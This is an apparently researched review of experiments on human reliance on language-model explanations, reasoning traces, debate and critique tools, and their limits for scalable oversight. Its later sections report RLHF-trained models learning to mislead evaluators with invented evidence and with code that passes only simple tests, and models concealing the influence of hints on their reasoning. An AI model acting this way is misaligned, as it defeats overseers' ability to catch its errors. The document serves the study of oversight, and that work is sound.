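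Feedback is harder to provide. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and prompt, and when they can see information that predicts the outcome. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

Sometimes a decision determines whether the person who made it can find out if it was right. Suppose a model recommends refusing 100 loan applicants, 30 of whom would have repaid, and the officer refuses 95 of them. The officer can learn the outcome for only the other five, so at least 25 of the model's 30 wrong refusals go undiscovered. But when the officer approves a loan that the model recommended and the borrower defaults, the officer finds out. Over time, the officer could learn to distrust the model's approvals but not its refusals.

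Employers could have people practise on old cases with known outcomes, so that they don't have to wait for feedback. But a bank's records lack outcomes for the people it refused loans. Practice also may not be enough to reveal a model's weak spots. Participants in Kruschel and colleagues' study practised on 16 cases with the correct answers and still missed most of the model's weak spots.

Teaching people where a model fails requires known answers only once, to find the patterns, but the lessons go out of date when the model changes. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five problem types on which GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5. These types accounted for 38% of its errors. For the later GPT-4o, they found only one such type, which accounted for 11% of its errors. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, a larger share of those mistakes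 may not fit any pattern simple enough to teach.

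## Explanations and reasoning written by language models

When a model's mistakes follow no simple pattern, people have to judge each answer individually. Language models seem well suited to help because they usually give reasons in ordinary language without being asked. But they can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, whether or not it is right.

To prepare an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 yes-or-no questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a usable paragraph every time. Participants who later read these paragraphs thought they justified the wrong answers about as well as the right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

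A model's written explanation also may not describe how it reached its answer, although people often assume it does. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine thought its responses were at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed.

### Rationales, traces, sources and counterarguments

Language models can support an answer in several ways, and each gives a reader something different to check. The table gives made-up examples for a model that wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil.

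| What the model provides | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "Brazil is by far the largest country on the continent." | Judge whether the reasons support the answer |
| Reasoning trace | Several paragraphs that recall population figures, try a division and start again | Look for a step that went wrong |
| Cited source | A link to a table of populations | Check the facts without relying on the model |
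| Argument for the other side | "Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is less than half." | Compare it with the argument for "yes" |

A **reasoning trace** is the text that some models write before they answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether traces influence answers by planting hints in the traces of three models. The hints reliably changed the models' answers, but when the researchers asked the models about this influence, their explanations systematically concealed it.

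Users often don't see a model's reasoning trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) argues that software should separately label kinds of evidence such as citations and rationales, because a citation identifies a source, while a rationale only states an approach.

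### Checking claims with ChatGPT or Wikipedia

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared written explanations with the evidence behind them. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge the truth of claims, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other crowd workers had based the claims on Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to judge.

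Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages. Others saw an explanation that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had written from those passages. The explanation's verdict on the claim was right 78% of the time. Another group saw two explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
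|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were almost as accurate with the passages (73%) as with the explanation (74%), and the explanation saved them a minute and a half per claim. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were less accurate than people who had no help.

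No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of this harm the reasons caused. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers were about 29% more accurate at rating trustworthiness with explanations, but it is also unclear how much the reasons themselves contributed.

Showing both sides reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more right answers. Their accuracy rose by 21 points when ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong and fell by 14 points when it was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time.

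Two-sided explanations are hard to use when ChatGPT makes up evidence for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers in career wins. The supporting explanation repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia, while the opposing explanation correctly put him fifth. Readers could not tell which was true without looking it up.

In other cases, ChatGPT's own text exposed its errors. It sometimes conceded the point it was supposed to dispute, and 27% of the reasons people gave for their decisions with two-sided explanations were that both sides reached the same conclusion. Contradictions also helped people who saw only one explanation. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was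 buried in the Bronx. In about 41% of the cases where people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself.

Adding the Wikipedia passages to ChatGPT's explanation did not reliably protect people from its mistakes. On claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who saw both were 43% accurate, not significantly better than the 35% with the explanation alone. Their accuracy was 11 points lower than with the passages alone, but groups of 16 are too small to be confident in that difference. People who saw both spent as long on each claim as those who saw only the passages, so they probably read the passages.

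### Links to sources

Kim and colleagues showed some answers without any explanation, a comparison missing from the fact-checking experiment. They told 308 people that a chatbot called Theta would help them with eight factual questions. Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and each person saw every combination.

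| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers at high rates partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so participants would have given many of these wrong answers without Theta.

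Explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity too early. People wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer alone, but only 28% of the time when it added an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click on any of the links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. This difference may be because people who click are more careful. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, so they were better than many that chatbots provide. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible, so false or irrelevant ones could do harm.

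Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the model is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have scored 69% with links alone and 74% with links and an explanation. But they would have caught fewer of its mistakes with the explanation than with links alone.

Contradictions helped people here too. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves; one, for example, answered "yes" to the question about Brazil and then gave populations of 213 million and 430 million. People were right 30% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 17% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may also have been easier. If better models contradict themselves less often,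 people will lose one of the few signs of error they seem able to use.

### Visual puzzles and law school questions

On one task, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found much larger benefits than most experiments do, but it found none on another. The participants were all university students with a background in science or engineering, and they were paid for each correct answer.

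In the first task, people saw a grid of shapes with one missing and chose which of eight options completed the pattern. In one experiment, seeing the AI's answer made 27 students about 13 points more accurate but no more confident. Then seeing a written explanation or heatmap raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but didn't improve their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the students were right about a third of the time both before and after the explanation.

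When the AI's answer differed from their own, people adopted it 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% of the time if they had been most confident.

Another experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student attempted ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students without the AI got 24.6% right, while the groups that saw its answer averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. None of the information added to the answer made a significant difference.

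Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. However, the differences in correction rate among the four groups with AI help were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

The two groups also worked with different AIs. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle. The researchers chose each group's puzzles so that its AI would be right on six out of ten. The groups therefore had different mistakes to catch, some of which may have been easier than others.

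Probabilities can be useful without anyone having to interpret them. The researchers tested a rule that used the AI's answer whenever the option it rated most likely led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities.

The second task used LSAT questions, with 80 students in four groups of 20. Each person answered ten questions, and GPT-5 was right on six of them. The expert explanations were those Bansal and colleagues had adapted from a prep book.

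| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Seeing GPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with seeing only its answers. The students who saw the explanations also did significantly better than every other group and were the only ones to beat GPT-5's own accuracy of 60%. This doesn't quite establish complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone, because no students answered the questions without help.

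People gained 16 points of overall accuracy by accepting more of GPT-5's right answers (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and the other 8 by correcting more of its wrong ones. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

The evidence for better recovery is also weaker than the evidence for better accuracy. The researchers report identical test results for both, so one is probably a copying error.

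### Persuasive explanations of predictions

A larger experiment, with 320 people, found no gain in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, half of the participants predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people had a high income. They saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were about 67% to 76% accurate, along with explanations it wrote in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. A comparison group saw only the predictions.

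None of the explanation styles significantly changed accuracy. People followed GPT-4o more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but the extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, as the researchers had expected. The extremely persuasive explanations seem to have put some people off, and they also slowed decisions.

In an exploratory analysis, people who saw explanations followed more correct predictions but also more wrong ones, and the wrong ones made up much of the increase. People who saw only predictions were better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Everyone learned the correct answer after each decision. Berger and colleagues had suggested that such feedback would make explanations useful, but it did not in this experiment.

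### Showing people the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace might help more than a rationale because it shows more of the work. Palod and colleagues tested this on maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the reasoning but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each group had 25 people.

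| What people saw with the answer | Right answers judged correct | Wrong answers judged correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the full trace made people accept 15 percentage points more right answers and only 2 points more wrong ones, which suggests that it contained some useful information. The results therefore don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. False trust, the share of answers judged correct that were actually wrong, was highest (47%) when people saw the answer alone. People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw the arguments for and against, but each group made only about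 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few points may be chance.

Full traces are also hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's traces the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of the kinds they saw. Summaries were easier, but they can leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

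*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people notice a flaw in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers read one step-by-step judgement about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning from a language model, then removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

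| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People were much better at noticing a contradiction than a missing step, probably because a contradiction is visible in the text. Those who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while those who reported one rated their trust at 1.99. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they trusted the model.

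Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced on their own, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of it. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because readers can fill in an obvious step. But the experiment probably overstates how much people notice in everyday use, where nobody asks them to look for errors.

Software could point readers to suspicious steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a reasoning trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims by searching the web and translates logical steps into formulas that another program can check. Users can follow an error in a diagram from where it began to the final answer.

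One user, a maths student, examined a 97-step calculation that ended in a wrong answer. The student followed the diagram backwards and found where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In another trace, the model produced a baseball statistic from memory, qualified it with "but I'm not sure", and later used it as fact.

ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty steps in 13 traces, compared with 66% when the researchers asked GPT-5 about each sentence. But only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty, compared with 43% for GPT-5, so a user would have to check about ten flagged steps to find three errors.

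Even a real error in a trace doesn't mean the answer is wrong, because models often correct themselves later. The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether it helped them judge answers more accurately than reading the plain trace. High ratings are weak evidence that it did. Conklin and North cite an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people liked reasoning traces but performed no better with them.

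### Why the results might differ

Explanations helped with LSAT questions but not with predictions about students or incomes, possibly because people can check an LSAT argument against the text but have no similar way to check a prediction.

This doesn't explain the results on the visual puzzles, whose answers people can also check. The researchers suggest that words explain shapes poorly, because people have to match each phrase to part of the picture. The written directions in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues had a similar problem.

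*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 204 people language-model rationales either as text or as a graph of connected claims. The graphs improved how well people's trust matched the model's correctness on verbal problems but worsened it on visual ones. On both kinds of problem, people preferred the less helpful format. These results count against the simple idea that diagrams work better for visual problems and text for verbal ones. A narrower version could still be right, because a graph of an argument is not a picture of the shapes in a visual problem.

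The LSAT explanations also covered more than the puzzle explanations, because the researchers asked GPT-5 to comment on all four options but asked Claude only to explain its choice. When GPT-5 was wrong, students could see its reason for rejecting the right answer and notice if that reason was weak. The results with arguments for and against are consistent with this.

However, in an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, giving people arguments for the model's top two LSAT answers did not improve their accuracy. Each of those arguments supported one option, whereas GPT-5 assessed every option, which may be more useful. The comparison group in the earlier experiment also saw the model's confidence, and people were already doing better than the model.

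Persuasion alone could have raised accuracy more in the new LSAT experiment, because students who saw only GPT-5's answers rejected more than a third of the right ones. If the explanations had made students accept 89.2% of right answers and left recovery unchanged, accuracy would still have risen from 48.5% to about 64.5%.

Persuasion can't explain why people also corrected more of GPT-5's mistakes, and this result most needs to be replicated. Each group had 20 people, who all saw wrong answers to the same four questions, and corrections rose from 22 out of 80 to 38. If GPT-5's comments on just one of those questions happened to reveal the mistake, as the contradiction about Brazil did, that question could account for most of the 16 additional corrections.

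## What the experiments imply for human oversight of AI

Researchers could count how often students wrongly trusted GPT-5 because the LSAT has an answer key. People who oversee AI often don't have one, and may have to judge work they could not have done themselves, such as a long computer program or a plan for a scientific experiment. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem **scalable oversight**, which means supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

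Overseers' judgements can also shape the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. If people rate convincing mistakes highly, the model learns to make them.

Most proposals for scalable oversight give people help from AI, such as a model that criticises another model's work. The experiments on explanations suggest that this help would add little on average and would often lead people to accept mistakes. But that conclusion depends on four premises:

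1. Overseers resemble the people in the experiments.
2. Their tools resemble the explanations tested.
3. The AI's errors resemble the errors in the experiments.
4. Average accuracy is the right measure of success.

### Overseers who know less than the model

Most participants in the experiments were lay people with a few minutes per case. Professional overseers may have training and more time, so the results could understate how well they would do. In Ma, Koedinger and colleagues' *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals, experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied it or checked it only superficially. But people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

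Whether a reviewer counts as an expert also depends on how capable the model is. An experienced programmer who reviews code from a much better programmer is in some ways a novice, so results from lay participants may be a reasonable guide to how well experts will oversee more capable models in the future.

Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called **sandwiching** that imitates that position. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants do the task with help from the model but not from experts. Researchers then use experts or an answer key to assess how well the participants did.

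Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions with four options. One group answered exam questions, many of which needed specialised knowledge. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time.

| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
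| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did about 10 points better than the model alone, a larger gain than most experiments on explanations have found. This may be partly because they could question it. Some asked for a quotation from the story that contained the answer, then checked it. Others restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself. The experiment can't show how much the questioning helped, because no participants saw only the model's answer.

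The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth from each group for doing better alone than the model did. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which overseers usually can't. Even when the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

### Arguments for opposing answers

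The second premise is that overseers' tools resemble the explanations tested in the experiments. One tool designed for oversight is **debate**, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a simple form of debate with arguments written by people. They gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. One group saw only the story, a second also saw short passages supporting each answer, and a third saw those passages and an argument for each answer. The writers had a strong incentive to mislead, because they earned 50 cents when a worker chose a wrong answer they had defended but only 10 cents when a worker chose a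 right answer they had defended.

| What workers saw | Accuracy, depending on how researchers picked the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and supporting passages | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| Story, passages and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The passages helped, but the arguments added nothing. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had stopped trusting the arguments or had ignored them from the start. The researchers thought arguments might work better if each side could respond to the other, so they added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but this did not help either.

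Debates between newer models have produced better results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the answers, with three turns each of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Other people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others. Their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

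The gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks, because much of it brought judges from below chance to slightly above it. Chance was 50%, since each question had two options, and the researchers had recruited judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it still got about a third of the questions wrong.

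### Critiques that point out flaws

Most explanations in earlier experiments supported the model's answer. A **critique** instead lists what might be wrong with it. The overseer then checks specific complaints, which is often easier than judging the whole answer. For example, someone may miss a bug in a program but recognise it once a critique points to the line.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), reviewers looked for flaws in summaries of long texts, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a language model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to notice. Reviewers found these flaws 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them.

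Reviewers who had the critiques found more real flaws without becoming much less accurate. To check whether the critiques just made reviewers complain about everything, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries which complaints were valid. They judged 71% of complaints valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

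A critique also can't help with a flaw it doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes detect a flawed summary without being able to write a critique explaining the flaw.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques on more realistic work. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers were contractors who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

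The contractors wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's comments than without them, but these were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors did remove some of CriticGPT's false alarms, so the combined reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than the reviews people wrote alone.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers. But picking them out is useful in itself if people don't have time to check every answer twice.

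These experiments are the best evidence that the second premise is wrong, and that results for ordinary explanations underestimate how much AI can help. However, they compared giving people critiques to giving them no help, rather than to simply warning them that something was wrong. The code was also short, whereas a fault in a large program or research project may depend on several parts that each look fine. AI can miss such faults too. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models were shown pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw, and often failed to pick the sound one. They favoured specific, conventional proposals even when the flaw was in the specific or conventional details.

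### Dividing the work between people and AI

Overseers can focus on the answers the AI is least confident about instead of checking every one. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

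The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Only showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy significantly. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (64.0% with it, 61.5% without).

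Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, likewise warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI.

The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters saw evidence. Some of the extra two points may come from practice, because the raters without evidence did the task earlier. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A tool that works for new overseers may therefore have to change as they gain experience.

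The same approach worked less well on a broader set of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 lay people on questions that required specialist knowledge, long reading or detecting deception. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and the best way of dividing the questions between people and the AI scored 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised the score to about 78%, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions to send.

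When the AI was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's first choice was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. As in the older experiments, the help mostly led people to accept right answers, and they still struggled to catch wrong ones.

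These methods also do not show how people could review the amount of work AI produces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on how people could keep up with all the code automated AI researchers write and the experiments they run. It also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production.

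### Rare, hidden and convincing errors

The third premise is that the AI's errors resemble those in the experiments, where the AI was often wrong on a fifth to a half of the cases, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. A good model may make one mistake in hundreds of answers, which makes checking seem less worthwhile and gives people less practice at recognising errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recounts the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people to monitor a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which is the work they are least suited to.

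The errors in the experiments were also mostly accidental. A model trained on human approval may learn to make errors that people are bad at noticing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing models before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program.

RLHF made people approve more of the models' answers but barely changed how many were right. On questions about texts, people approved 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. When the training used a different source of human ratings, approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

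The models learned to exploit weaknesses in how people check answers. On questions about texts, they learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, evaluators usually tried a couple of simple inputs, and the model learned to write faulty programs that worked on those. The researchers had not instructed the models to mislead anyone, but they had rewarded the programming model for passing just the two simplest tests, to imitate what evaluators did. The models were also small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes.

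This is a strong reason to think that the earlier experiments overestimate how useful explanations are for oversight. LIME and SHAP explanations don't adapt to their readers, but training can make a language model's explanations more persuasive without making its answers better.

A system that is trying to hide something would be even harder to oversee. Xu and colleagues included three sets of tasks that required detecting deception. On these, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so people could not use it to tell which cases needed a person. Splitting a case into smaller questions didn't help either. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the system giving it was behaving suspiciously.

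When checking for deception, people tended to notice signs of everyday fraud or manipulation, while the AI tended to notice technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. In principle, each could catch deception the other missed, but the experiment did not produce a reliable way to combine them.

### When average accuracy is the wrong measure

The fourth premise fails most clearly when errors are rare, because someone who approves everything is then almost always right but catches no errors. Measuring oversight requires separate figures for how many errors people catch and how many false alarms they raise.

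In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. If the same experts checked 1,000 ratings, of which 10 were wrong, they would catch about 4 of the errors and object to 99 correct ratings, so only about 1 in 25 of their objections would be right.

Raising 99 false alarms to stop four serious errors may be acceptable if a second look takes little time or effort, but it may not be if each objection delays a patient's treatment. The experts in this study also often failed to act on their doubts. They changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error, not much more than the 17% for correct ratings.

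When a model is trained on human ratings, the pattern of people's mistakes can matter more than the number. Many random mistakes cancel out over thousands of ratings, but if raters consistently prefer confident answers, their ratings push the model toward giving them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critiques could introduce consistent biases even while helping people find more bugs. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models but did not test this, because training separate models with and without critiques would have been too expensive.

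### Proofs that software can check

Machine-checked proof comes closest to removing the need to trust either the AI or the person checking it. The AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to follow the proof or know how the AI found it. Fok and Weld argued that explanations are useful when they let people verify an answer, and here software verifies it for them.

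A person still has to judge whether the AI proved the right statement. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the AI proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, so the statement also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

This is much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires noticing what is missing. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, most readers overlooked a missing step in a model's reasoning. The full statement is short and well known for a sorting program, but it could run to many pages for a hospital's record system. The people who know what the hospital needs may also be unable to read the formal language.

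Many of the questions overseers face, such as whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is harmful, cannot be stated exactly in formal logic. The AI can offer evidence, but a person has to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, as *Flow-by-Flow* summarises it, people must be able to monitor the system and to detect and deal with anomalies. They must also be able to override its output or stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

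People may overrely on an AI even when they know it can be wrong. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, but the raters still overrelied on it when they saw its reasoning and verdict. A company that wanted to know whether its overseers could catch errors would learn more by planting some and counting how many they caught than by checking whether they knew the AI could make them.

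These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, but did not change what they require. For high-risk systems built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028.
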